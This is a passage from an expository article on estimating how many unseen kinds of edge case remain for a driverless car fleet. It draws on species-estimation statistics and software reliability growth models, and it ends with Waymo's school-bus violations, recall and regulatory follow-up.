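How engineers group encounters matters far more. Merging 100 of the singletons into common kinds, as before, cuts the minimum from 446 to 161. Splitting each of the 70 pairs leaves 390 singletons and no pairs, so the formula would divide by zero. For that case, Chao and Colwell substitute roughly $f_1(f_1-1)/2$, which gives about 76,000. Under the same two regroupings, the unseen share ranged only from 15% to 39%.

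Another version of Chao's formula counts sampling units, such as days, instead of encounters. A kind is then a singleton if the fleet recorded it on exactly one day, however many cars met it. Chao and Colwell explain that this version requires independent days but not independent sightings. If 200 cars mishandle the same festival diversion over a weekend, that kind counts as recorded on two days instead of 200 times.

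### New kinds in the next few million miles

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Irving Good and George Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce the calculation, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts in Corbet's table:

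$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75.$$

If the further driving is $t$ times as long as the driving in the log, the general formula for the number of new kinds is

$$\hat N(t) = f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - f_4 t^4 + \dots$$

The formula comes from the probabilities behind Chao's bound. Kind $i$ is missing from the log with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$ and appears in the further driving with probability $1 - e^{-t\lambda_i}$. Expanding the second expression as a power series and multiplying by the first gives terms of the form $t^k \times e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^k/k!$, with alternating signs. Apart from the factor $t^k$, each term is the probability that the log contains kind $i$ exactly $k$ times. Summing these probabilities over all kinds gives the expected value of $f_k$, which the developer can replace with the observed count without knowing how many kinds exist.

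For another 5 million miles, $t = 0.5$, and the invented log gives

$$125 - 17.5 + 3.75 - 1 \approx 110.$$

The 34 most common kinds can change this estimate by only about one. At today's rate of one new kind per 40,000 miles, the fleet would find 125 in 5 million miles, but it should find fewer because the rate falls as it discovers more kinds. The estimate's root-mean-square error is at most about 15 kinds, according to a variance bound from Orlitsky and colleagues.

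Few of these new kinds would appear often enough to provide much training data. Hao and Li, in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity*, extend the series to count only new kinds that will appear at least a given number of times. On the invented log, about 13 of the 110 would appear twice or more in the next 5 million miles. Engineers would have only one example of nearly all the others.

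The plain series is hard to improve on for forecasts up to a doubling of the data. Eriksson proves that any other estimator with certain natural symmetries has a worst-case rate of error no better than that of always predicting zero. One of these symmetries is that if two fleets drive in cities with no kinds of edge case in common, their separate forecasts should add up to the forecast from their combined logs. He also solves an open problem by giving a sound way to calculate a margin of error around the forecast.

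Once the log more than doubles, $t$ exceeds 1 and its powers grow instead of shrinking. The 34 most common kinds in the log account for 456 encounters, so at least one of them has 14 or more. At $t = 2$, that kind alone changes the estimate by at least $2^{14}$, or 16,384, although the next 2,000 encounters cannot contain more than 2,000 new kinds. Hao and Li describe an experiment in which the estimate sometimes became negative even when $t$ was between 1.3 and 1.5.

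Dropping the later terms doesn't fix this, because the result then depends heavily on where the series stops. Orlitsky and colleagues stop it at a random point and average over the possible stopping points. Stopping one term later tends to reverse the direction of the error, so much of it cancels. In practice, each term gets a weight that shrinks for kinds recorded more often. For another 20 million miles, their recommended weights give

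$$\tfrac{15}{16}(500) - \tfrac{11}{16}(280) + \tfrac{5}{16}(240) - \tfrac{1}{16}(256) \approx 335.$$

Kinds recorded more than four times drop out entirely.

This smoothed series works for values of $t$ up to some multiple of $\log n$, and Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no method can go substantially further without assumptions about how common the kinds are. Because a logarithm grows very slowly, expanding the invented log from a thousand encounters to a million would only double the largest $t$ the forecast could reach.

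To forecast further ahead, a developer has to assume something about the tail. Like earlier researchers, Eriksson assumes a power law, in which the number of kinds increases regularly as they become rarer. He estimates its exponent as the fraction of recorded kinds that are singletons. In the invented log that is 250/400, or 0.625, so the forecast is $400\,[(1+t)^{0.625} - 1]$. The table compares the two approaches.

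| Further driving | Good–Toulmin, smoothed beyond a doubling | Root-mean-square error, at most about | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million miles | 110 | 15 | 115 |
| 20 million miles | 335 | 75 | 395 |
| 50 million miles | 567 | 310 | 826 |
| 990 million miles | out of range | – | 6,700 |

Under a power law, the fleet would never stop finding new kinds. If there were only 446 unseen kinds, all equally common, it would find practically all of them in the next 990 million miles and then no more. A developer can partly check the power-law assumption, because it implies that the fraction of kinds seen only once should stay roughly constant as the log grows. Corbet noticed this pattern in his butterflies. But even if the fraction has stayed steady for 10 million miles, it may change over the next billion.

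Forecasts are also unreliable when many kinds arrive together. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an explorer finds either all of them or none. Similarly, a fleet that has driven only in summer could meet many new kinds of edge case at once when it snows. Eriksson shows that the Good–Toulmin forecast is reliable when each independent unit of sampling, such as a day, contains at most a fixed number of kinds, but forecasting is hopeless when that number has no limit.

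### A million kinds that leave no trace

Chao's formula gives a minimum, but no method can calculate a maximum from the log alone.

In an imaginary plain city, the invented fleet has 446 unseen kinds of edge case. An imaginary strange city is the same except for a million extra kinds, each accounting for one encounter in a billion and together making up 0.1% of encounters. A log of 1,000 encounters from the strange city would contain one of these extra kinds on average, adding one singleton to about 250. That would raise the estimated unseen share only from 25% to 25.1% and Chao's minimum only from 446 to 450, although the true number of unseen kinds is more than two thousand times as large.

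More data analysis would not help. About 37% of logs from the strange city would contain none of the million kinds ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$), and those logs look exactly like logs from the plain city. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on the number of kinds and is right at least 95% of the time in any city. In the strange city, it can give a limit below a million at most 5% of the time, so it must give a limit of a million or more for at least 86% of logs from the plain city, where that limit is far too high. If the million kinds made up only 0.001% of encounters, 99% of logs would contain none of them, and the method would have to give a limit that high for about 95% of logs from the plain city. The same argument works for a billion kinds, or any other number.

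Orlitsky and colleagues point out that, however large the sample, there could be infinitely many kinds too rare to appear in it. Statisticians who estimate the total number of kinds therefore assume that no kind is rarer than some known limit. If every kind made up at least one encounter in a million, a useful estimate would take very roughly 72,000 encounters, or 720 million miles for the invented fleet. But nobody has grounds for assuming such a limit in driving, where a combination of costume, weather and roadworks could be rarer than one encounter in a million.

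The extra kinds could still matter a great deal. The fleet has an encounter every 10,000 miles, so it would meet one of the million extra kinds about once per 10 million miles. If half of those encounters killed someone, they would cause one death per 20 million miles. The fleet's other encounters would cause more deaths than that only if more than one in 2,000 was fatal. Nearly every death from the extra kinds would involve a kind that the fleet had never met before, so fixing the car's response to that kind would do almost nothing to prevent the next death.

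The unseen share does include these million kinds, which is a good reason to prefer it to a count. Böhme's reasoning about software flaws implies that unseen kinds cannot cause deaths more often than the fleet meets them. In the invented log, that limits such deaths to one per 40,000 miles, which is far too weak a limit to reassure anyone. A tighter limit would require some knowledge of how deadly the unseen kinds are, which a count of sightings does not provide.

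### Two teams searching the same roads

Chao developed her 1987 bound for capture–recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. A developer could do something similar with two teams that search separately for kinds of edge case, perhaps one reading driving logs and the other running cars on a test track.

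Suppose team A finds 60 kinds, team B finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. Team B has found a third of A's kinds. If it has also found a third of all kinds, its 50 imply a total of 150:

$$\hat K = \frac{60 \times 50}{20} = 150.$$

Together the teams have found 90 kinds, so about 60 remain. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If 15 kinds had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would have been 200, and with 25 it would have been 120.

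This reasoning assumes that a kind on A's list is no more likely than any other kind to be on B's. The assumption fails badly if the teams share a blind spot. Suppose both use the same labelling software, which mistakes people in yellow raincoats for road signs, and that this and similar flaws hide 150 further kinds from both teams. There are then 300 kinds in total, but the lists are unchanged and the estimate is still 150.

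The estimate can be too low even when the teams work independently, because some kinds are harder to spot than others. Suppose each team has a 50% chance of finding each of 100 easy kinds and a 5% chance of finding each of 200 hard kinds. On average, each team finds 50 easy kinds and 10 hard ones, for a total of 60, and the two lists share 25 easy kinds and 0.5 hard ones. The estimate is therefore $60 \times 60/25.5$, or about 141, less than half the true total of 300.

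The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks for trouble in rain and the other around construction zones, their findings will overlap little, which raises the estimate. Shared blind spots are the greater worry for safety, though, because they make the estimate too low. Two teams at one company are likely to have the same sensors, recordings and ideas about what looks dangerous.

Chao's formula treats the two searches as two sampling units. In the original example, 70 kinds appear on only one list and 20 on both, and the formula gives a minimum of 61 unseen kinds, close to the 60 from capture–recapture. The result is a minimum because the formula allows some kinds to be harder to find than others. When kinds differ in this way, developers should read the capture–recapture figure as a minimum too. An outside team with different sensors and its own methods would do more to make the estimate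 credible than a third team inside the company.

### What "complete" means for a list of scenarios

Researchers who test driving systems often ask when a list of traffic scenarios is complete. Hauer and colleagues approach this question using the coupon collector's problem, which they illustrate with collectable pictures of football players. A collector who buys pictures one at a time needs, on average, about 225 purchases to fill an album of 50 equally common pictures, including 50 purchases for the last missing picture. When some pictures are rarer than others, the time needed to fill the album depends largely on the rarest ones.

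Hauer and colleagues use their simulation, which adds one hypothetical new type to the known ones, as a stopping rule. A developer can stop collecting once it has more samples than the simulation requires and no new type has appeared. In one example based on an invented distribution, a developer has 50,000 samples of highway driving. If the new type makes up 0.01% of scenarios, the developer needs 46,561 samples to be 99% confident of seeing it and all the known types, so the list counts as complete. If the new type is ten times rarer, the developer needs 512,982 samples and would have to keep driving.

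"Complete" here means the list should contain every kind above a stated frequency. The researchers acknowledge that this frequency is hard to choose in advance. They also warn that the method assumes independent samples, and that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains.

Hauer and colleagues conclude from their example that, with a probability of 99%, no type as common as 0.01% remains undiscovered. The calculation doesn't quite support this, because it gives the chance that the developer would have seen one such type if it existed, and there may be many. If there are 100 types at 0.01% each, then after 50,000 samples the chance of having missed any particular one is only 0.7%, but the chance of having missed at least one is about 49%.

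Roßberg and colleagues sorted drone recordings from a public data set called highD into categories. Each sample describes three seconds of driving by a vehicle and up to eight neighbours, with their positions and speeds. A neural network compresses the sample into a short list of numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a fixed number of typical scenarios, or categories, which it learns during training. It then uses that scenario to reconstruct the original movements approximately. More categories gave better reconstructions. On samples not used in training, the error fell from 4.40 with 64 categories to 2.70 with 253.

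The 9,841 training samples were enough only with 64 categories and a threshold of 0.1%. At 0.01%, the list of 64 categories required about 29,500 samples and the list of 253 about 39,100, so none of the lists was complete. At 0.001%, all three required roughly 300,000 samples, because the hypothetical new category was much rarer than the known ones. The researchers found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

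Two features of the study limit what it can show about real roads. To train the network, Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. The category frequencies in the calculation therefore differ from those of highway traffic, where drivers mostly stay in lane. The network also assigns every sample to the nearest existing category, however poorly it fits. A car that swerves around a mattress could be grouped with ordinary lane changes, and the list of categories would look just as complete as before.

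De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) measured the same highD recordings differently in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. They distinguish coverage, the extent to which the data capture the aspects of driving that interest the developer, from completeness, the extent to which nothing is missing from the data. For example, a recording that omits the path of a nearby car is incomplete, but the scenarios drawn from it may still cover every item on the developer's checklist. Completeness in this sense concerns missing detail, whereas Hauer and Roßberg use the word for missing categories.

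The researchers extracted more than 200,000 scenarios from the recordings, in ten categories such as a vehicle cutting in ahead. They also chose 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Every tag appeared in at least ten scenarios of every category, so coverage by that measure was 100%. A second measure was the share of recorded time that belonged to any scenario, which was about 75%. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%.

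De Gelder and colleagues point out that categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also achieve full coverage over time, but would miss important details. Software that detects scenarios that never happened can also produce a high score. The researchers accept an earlier argument that the number of failures found is a poor measure of coverage because nobody knows the total. They leave a measure of completeness to future research.

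Coverage is useful for finding gaps in a test programme. If the checklist includes night driving in rain and the data contain none, the developer knows what to collect next. But a checklist contains only what somebody thought of, so even full coverage gives no estimate of how many kinds nobody has imagined. The coupon collector's method can give some information about those kinds if they are common enough.

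The invented fleet can be confident of having met only kinds that are quite common. After 1,000 encounters, it would have a 95% chance of having met any particular kind that makes up 0.3% of encounters. It could be 95% confident of having met every kind, however many there are, only for kinds that each make up at least about 0.8% of encounters. The fleet would have to drive 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of meeting a particular kind that makes up 0.01% of encounters, and 30 trillion miles to have the same chance of meeting any particular one of the strange city's million kinds.

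## How much safer does a car become when its known edge cases are fixed?

We assume for now that once the developer has recorded and fixed a kind of edge case, the fleet never mishandles that kind again. Real repairs sometimes fail, so this assumption gives the largest improvement that finding and fixing can achieve. After the developer has fixed every known kind, the fleet mishandles only unseen kinds, and the rate of mishandled encounters falls from $r$ per mile to $rU$. The invented fleet started with 100 mishandled encounters per million miles and an unseen share of 25%, so repairing all 400 known kinds would leave it with 25 per million, a fourfold improvement. Deaths would fall in the same proportion only if the unseen kinds were as deadly, on average, as the known ones.

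Further improvement requires more driving. How much each extra mile helps depends on whether the remaining failure rate comes from a few kinds of failure or a great many.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

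As before, a kind of surprise that occurs $\lambda$ times per mile stays unseen for $T$ miles with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. For the 100-kind fleet, a billion-mile test would show each kind about ten times, and the chance of missing any particular one is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. Repairing what the test revealed would almost certainly eliminate all 100 kinds. For the 100,000-kind fleet, the chance of missing any particular kind is $e^{-0.01}$, or 99%. The test would produce about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. After the developer successfully repaired them, about 99,000 kinds would remain, and the cars would meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Halving the original rate would take 69 billion miles of testing.

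At first, the two developers could not tell their fleets apart. After 10 million miles, each would have had about ten surprises, and even in the 100-kind fleet there is a 63% chance that ten surprises would all be of different kinds. By 100 million miles, the difference would be obvious. If neither developer had made repairs, 100 surprises would cover only about 63 kinds in the 100-kind fleet but nearly 100 in the other.

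*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises occur and suggests that this rate can show how many unknowns are left. The two fleets are a counterexample, because they have surprises equally often but one has a thousand times as many kinds of surprise. The article's more modest claim, that infrequent surprises now predict infrequent surprises in the near future, holds for both fleets.

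Repairs also make the earlier estimates harder to use. If the developer successfully fixes each kind of failure after it first appears, every kind appears in the failure log exactly once, so $f_1/n$ is 100% whatever the true unseen share. The per-mile estimate, $f_1/T$, becomes the average rate of new kinds since testing began, which is higher than the current rate if the car has improved. A developer could avoid this by running the old software on new recordings and continuing to count the failures it would have made. Otherwise, the main evidence left is how the gaps between new kinds lengthen over time.

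### Why a heavy tail slows progress

Real kinds of edge case differ in frequency. Common ones tend to appear first, so early repairs remove a large part of the failure rate and later repairs remove less and less. If kind $i$ occurs $\lambda_i$ times per mile and the developer repairs each kind as soon as it appears, the expected failure rate after $T$ miles is

$$R(T) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T}.$$

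This is also the rate at which the fleet meets new kinds, because with perfect repairs every failure is a new kind.

Under the power law fitted to the invented log, the number of kinds found grows in proportion to $T^{0.625}$. The rate at which new kinds turn up is the slope of that curve, so it falls in proportion to $T^{-0.375}$.

| Total miles driven | Kinds found and repaired | Miles per new kind |
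|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 400 | 40,000 |
| 100 million | 1,700 | 95,000 |
| 1 billion | 7,100 | 225,000 |
| 10 billion | 30,000 | 533,000 |

Each tenfold increase in driving makes the cars only about 2.4 times safer by this measure and requires about four times as many repairs in total. Cutting the rate to one new kind per 400,000 miles, a tenth of the rate in the first row, would take about 4.6 billion miles and 18,600 repairs. Another tenfold reduction would take about 2 trillion miles.

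A growing fleet can therefore become safer per mile and still have more failures per day. If its daily mileage and total mileage both grow tenfold, its daily failures rise about fourfold. This fits Koopman's warning that larger fleets will bring more trouble from edge cases.

### Does driving have such a tail?

In his 2018 slides, Koopman put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution". In the abstract of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote that such a tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it. By 2026 he was more confident. He argues that ordinary things combine in a huge number of ways, that local customs matter, and that the world keeps changing. He also contends that companies have spent a few tens of billions of dollars and concluded that they cannot catch every edge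 case.

These are good reasons to expect a great many kinds of failure, but they don't establish how much of the failure rate comes from the rarest ones. A million kinds that together occur once in a trillion miles would hardly matter. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the "long-tail challenge" as handling seemingly endless low-probability events, but that description doesn't measure how much those events contribute to the failure rate either.

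In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a power law with one or two parameters describes the random variation in how human-driven and automated vehicles behave, especially in rare cases. They argue that simulators often produce unrealistic collision rates because they model these rare cases badly. But the distribution of unusual behaviour is different from the distribution of kinds of failure. A thousand exceptionally hard stops might all have the same cause, and a single repair could then prevent them.

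A developer could test for a heavy tail by measuring how much the rate of new kinds falls each time its total mileage doubles. Under the power law above, every doubling cuts the rate by 23%. In the 100-kind fleet, going from 100 million to 200 million miles cuts it by 63%, and the next doubling cuts it by 86%. Cuts that keep growing like this would be evidence against a heavy tail, but they only become clear after many miles. Between 10 million and 20 million miles, the 100-kind fleet's rate falls by less than 10%, which is a smaller cut than under the power law.

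The comparison is informative only if the developer keeps the same city, grouping method and review standard throughout. If reviewers tire of reporting harmless oddities, for instance, the rate will fall even if the car has not improved.

### What software engineers learned from debugging

In the 1980s, Edward Adams analysed design errors in IBM software and found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution (summarised in Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). According to Ladkin (2005), the best statistical testing can detect only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 operating hours. A 5,000-year fault is about 440 times rarer than that.

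Faults this rare can still be found if enough customers run the same program. A 5,000-year fault appears about once a year across 5,000 machines running continuously, but removing it makes almost no difference to any one customer. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from a relatively small number of frequent faults, which customers encountered early in a program's life.

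Engineers developed reliability growth models to predict how quickly debugging would pay off. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes them as estimates of how a system's reliability improves with the amount of testing, and notes their use in planning tests of defence equipment. One early example, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, assumes that a program starts with $N$ equally frequent faults. In the form that Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, gives, the failure rate before the $i$-th failure is

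$$\phi(N - i + 1),$$

where $\phi$ is the rate of a single fault. Each repair lowers the total by $\phi$.

Both imaginary fleets follow this model if their developers repair each kind of failure immediately. A statistician would estimate $N$ from how quickly the gaps between failures lengthen. In the 100,000-kind fleet, the average gap would lengthen by only 1% over a billion miles, but an average of 1,000 gaps has a random error of about 3%. The statistician therefore couldn't tell whether there were 100,000 kinds, a billion kinds or no improvement at all.

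Some faults in real programs cause failures more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of tests on a military command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program only about 3.6 times more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini consistently found such diminishing returns in their own work.

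They also warn that no single growth model works everywhere and that forecasts hold only if future use resembles the testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds that choosing a model is even harder for self-driving cars, because outsiders know little about how the systems learn. It recommends checking each model's past predictions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) did this with 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and improved the forecasts by correcting for earlier errors. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) fitted software reliability curves to California's disengagement records, adjusting for changing mileage.

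These studies can help predict the next month's disengagements, but they provide little information about unseen kinds of edge case. A disengagement may involve a new kind, an old kind or no edge case at all, and the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator, according to the 2020 study itself. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* suggests a more useful count of only those incidents caused by something the developer had not known it needed to handle.

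The shape of the tail is uncertain even for ordinary software. Adams fitted a power law to the IBM faults, but Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites later work in which a log-normal distribution fitted the same data better. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the fault rates follow a bell curve. One reason to expect this shape is that a fault deep inside a program causes a failure only after a particular series of branches, so its rate is a product of many probabilities. The rate of an edge case that requires rain, a bend and a person holding a pole could also be a product of many probabilities.

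A log-normal distribution's tail eventually thins out faster than a power law's, so after enough driving, a developer would see repairs improve safety more quickly. But the two curves can look alike over the range an engineer has observed. When Bishop and Bloomfield measured how often each part of a 10,000-line program ran, the log-normal curve fitted well overall but sometimes fitted poorly in the tails, which matter most for rare failures.

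### A limit that does not depend on the shape of the tail

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* derives a limit on the remaining failure rate that requires only the number of faults. It assumes that each fault causes failures at a constant rate, that engineers remove each fault after its first failure, and that removing one fault does not affect the others.

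As in the sum for $R(T)$, a fault with rate $\lambda$ contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda T}$ to the expected failure rate after $T$ miles. A very frequent fault contributes little because engineers have probably removed it, and a very rare one contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. The worst case lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\lambda e^{-\lambda T} = (1-\lambda T)\,e^{-\lambda T} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{T}.$$

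At that value the fault contributes $1/(eT)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. No fault can contribute more, so for $N$ faults

$$R(T) \le \frac{N}{eT}.$$

After a billion miles, the bound is 3.7 failures per 100 million miles if $N$ is 100, and 3,700 if $N$ is 100,000. The actual rates for the two imaginary fleets are about 0.005 and 99. The bound is exact only when every fault occurs about once in the distance driven, which happens at 100 million miles for the fleet with 100 kinds of fault and at 100 billion miles for the other.

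For the 100,000-kind fleet, the bound after a billion miles is 37 times the failure rate before any repairs, so it is useless on its own. Bishop and Bloomfield improve it by adding a measurement of the starting rate, $R_0$. As long as $T$ is less than $N/R_0$, the worst case is for all the faults to be equally frequent, which gives

$$R(T) \le R_0\, e^{-R_0T/N}.$$

With 100,000 kinds of failure and a starting rate of 100 failures per 100 million miles, this works out at 99 failures per 100 million miles. No other mix of 100,000 kinds with the same starting rate would therefore improve less over a billion miles than the 100,000-kind fleet.

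If engineers overlook some failures and need $d$ of them, on average, to notice and fix a fault, the bound grows to $Nd/(eT)$. If the developer of the 100-kind fleet noticed only one encounter in 1,000, as in the raincoat example, the fleet's failure rate would fall by just 1% over a billion miles, the same as if there were 100,000 kinds. Better detection could help this developer far more than extra driving.

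Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure data. In an experiment with 31 distinct faults, most of the times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicted. Records from telephone exchanges also broadly fit the bound, though reliability dipped when new exchanges came into service and used the software in different ways. A robotaxi company should expect a similar dip when it enters a new city. For some comparisons, including the exchanges, the researchers had to assume that the true number of faults was about 1.5 times the known number, so the evidence supports the bound's shape more than it tests its exact level.

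There is no trustworthy value of $N$ for a driverless fleet. Software engineers can roughly estimate it from a program's length, but the number of edge cases also depends on what happens in the street. Chao's formula doesn't help, because it gives a minimum number of unseen kinds and this bound requires a maximum. Bishop and Bloomfield note that if there were infinitely many infinitesimally rare faults, testing and repair would not improve the failure rate at all.

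### When the number of kinds matters

A passenger riding tonight faces the same risk in either imaginary fleet. That risk, and the decision whether to put today's software on the road unchanged, depend on the total rate of failure and on how often a failure kills someone, not on the number of kinds of failure.

The number of kinds matters when a developer promises that its cars will become safer as they drive. The developer can compare the planned mileage with $N/R_0$, the average distance between encounters with the same kind of failure when all kinds are equally common. This distance is 100 million miles for the fleet with 100 kinds and 100 billion miles for the other. Driving several times that distance is enough to find nearly every kind, while driving a hundredth of it finds almost none. When some kinds are more common than others, the developer should apply this comparison to those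 that make up most of the failure rate.

When there are many very rare kinds of surprise, measures that work on all of them help more than individual repairs. If the cars in the 100,000-kind fleet could recognise half of their surprises as unfamiliar and slow down safely, the rate of unsafe surprises would halve without anyone identifying the kinds. Finding and fixing individual kinds would take 69 billion miles to achieve the same reduction. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends making cars both robust to novelty and able to detect when they have met a surprise.

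### Can one repair fix related cases?

The calculation for the 100,000-kind fleet assumes that the developer learns about only one kind from each failure. This may underestimate the benefit of a fix, because a neural network learns patterns that can apply to several kinds. If engineers add images of people in yellow raincoats to the training data, the network may also get better at handling construction vests, yellow umbrellas and other things that nobody has recorded.

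How much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds of failure a typical repair fixes. The table divides the 100,000 kinds into equal groups, on the assumption that repairing one kind repairs its whole group.

| Kinds fixed by each repair | Separate repairs needed | Miles per surprise after a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.7 million |
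| 1,000 | 100 | 22 billion |

Fixing ten kinds of failure at a time barely helps, but if each repair fixes 1,000, the fleet improves exactly as fast as the 100-kind fleet. The objection could therefore be decisive, but only if each repair fixes very many kinds. $N$ in the bound would then count the separate repairs needed, which could be far fewer than the situations a person would call different.

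Some failures seem likely to have the same fix. The early perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing apparently had a single weakness that affected both rainwear and work clothes. Koopman uses road surfaces to show where learning is harder. A damp road falls between the dry and wet roads in a training set, though the network may still treat it arbitrarily as one or the other. A frozen road lies far outside both groups, so examples of dry and wet roads don't teach the network how to handle it. Extra data may also fail to teach the right distinction, as with the hand-held stop sign.

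The limited public evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little support to the optimistic rows of the table. Koopman doubts that training will overcome the heavy tail in the foreseeable future. The trouble with school buses is also evidence against wide generalisation, since training that does not reliably fix the original failure is unlikely to fix many related ones. But neither shows how many unseen kinds of failure a successful repair removes.

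Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as equivalent to a repair in a growth model, but warn that evidence about a system may no longer be valid when its model changes. Retraining can change how the car responds to situations unrelated to the original failure, for better or worse. This violates Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Pan and colleagues list growth models that account for model versions as a direction for research.

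A developer could measure the benefit directly by retraining the network on raincoats alone and then testing it on recordings of construction vests kept out of the training data. Repeating this for many pairs of related failures would show how much fixing one failure typically helps with related ones, at least among the kinds of failure the developer already knows about.

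## Do repaired failures stay repaired?

The growth models above assume that a repair removes a failure for good. The public record of Waymo's problems with school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads is detailed enough to check that assumption. Waymo's cars kept making the same kind of mistake around school buses and construction zones after the company had updated its whole fleet. For floods, Waymo first kept its cars away from the water while it worked on a repair.

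Much of the detail comes from recall reports on NHTSA's website. Waymo wrote these reports, so the causes and dates in them are the company's own account.

### School buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In October 2025, NHTSA opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after the media reported that a Waymo vehicle had broken this rule in Georgia.

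In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the failure to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on before the stop arm went back in. Engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

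Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. It linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts.

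The violations continued. In a letter dated 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that software updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that can't explain later cases. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine, and that Austin's had continued after the December recall. Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters every week.

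The Austin district also tried to help Waymo train its cars. It provided a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. The official who supplied the buses said "another two or three violations" followed.

A short test like this could hardly have confirmed a repair anyway. Suppose the faulty software failed in one of every 1,000 encounters with a school bus. It would have had about a 90% chance of getting through 100 staged encounters without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. Its fleet could have that many encounters in a week or so of ordinary service, but somebody would have to check what the cars did in each one.

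At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

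This failure is new if engineers group failures by cause, since the car stopped and a person gave it the wrong answer, but it is a recurrence of "passes a stopped school bus" if they group failures by situation. Grouping by situation is more useful for protecting children at the bus stop, because a developer that tracks only causes could correctly mark the August regression as repaired while its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

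On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

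The repair may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while the period after the repair lasted almost a year and included perhaps 35 weeks of school. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. These incident counts are invented because, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the real total is not public.

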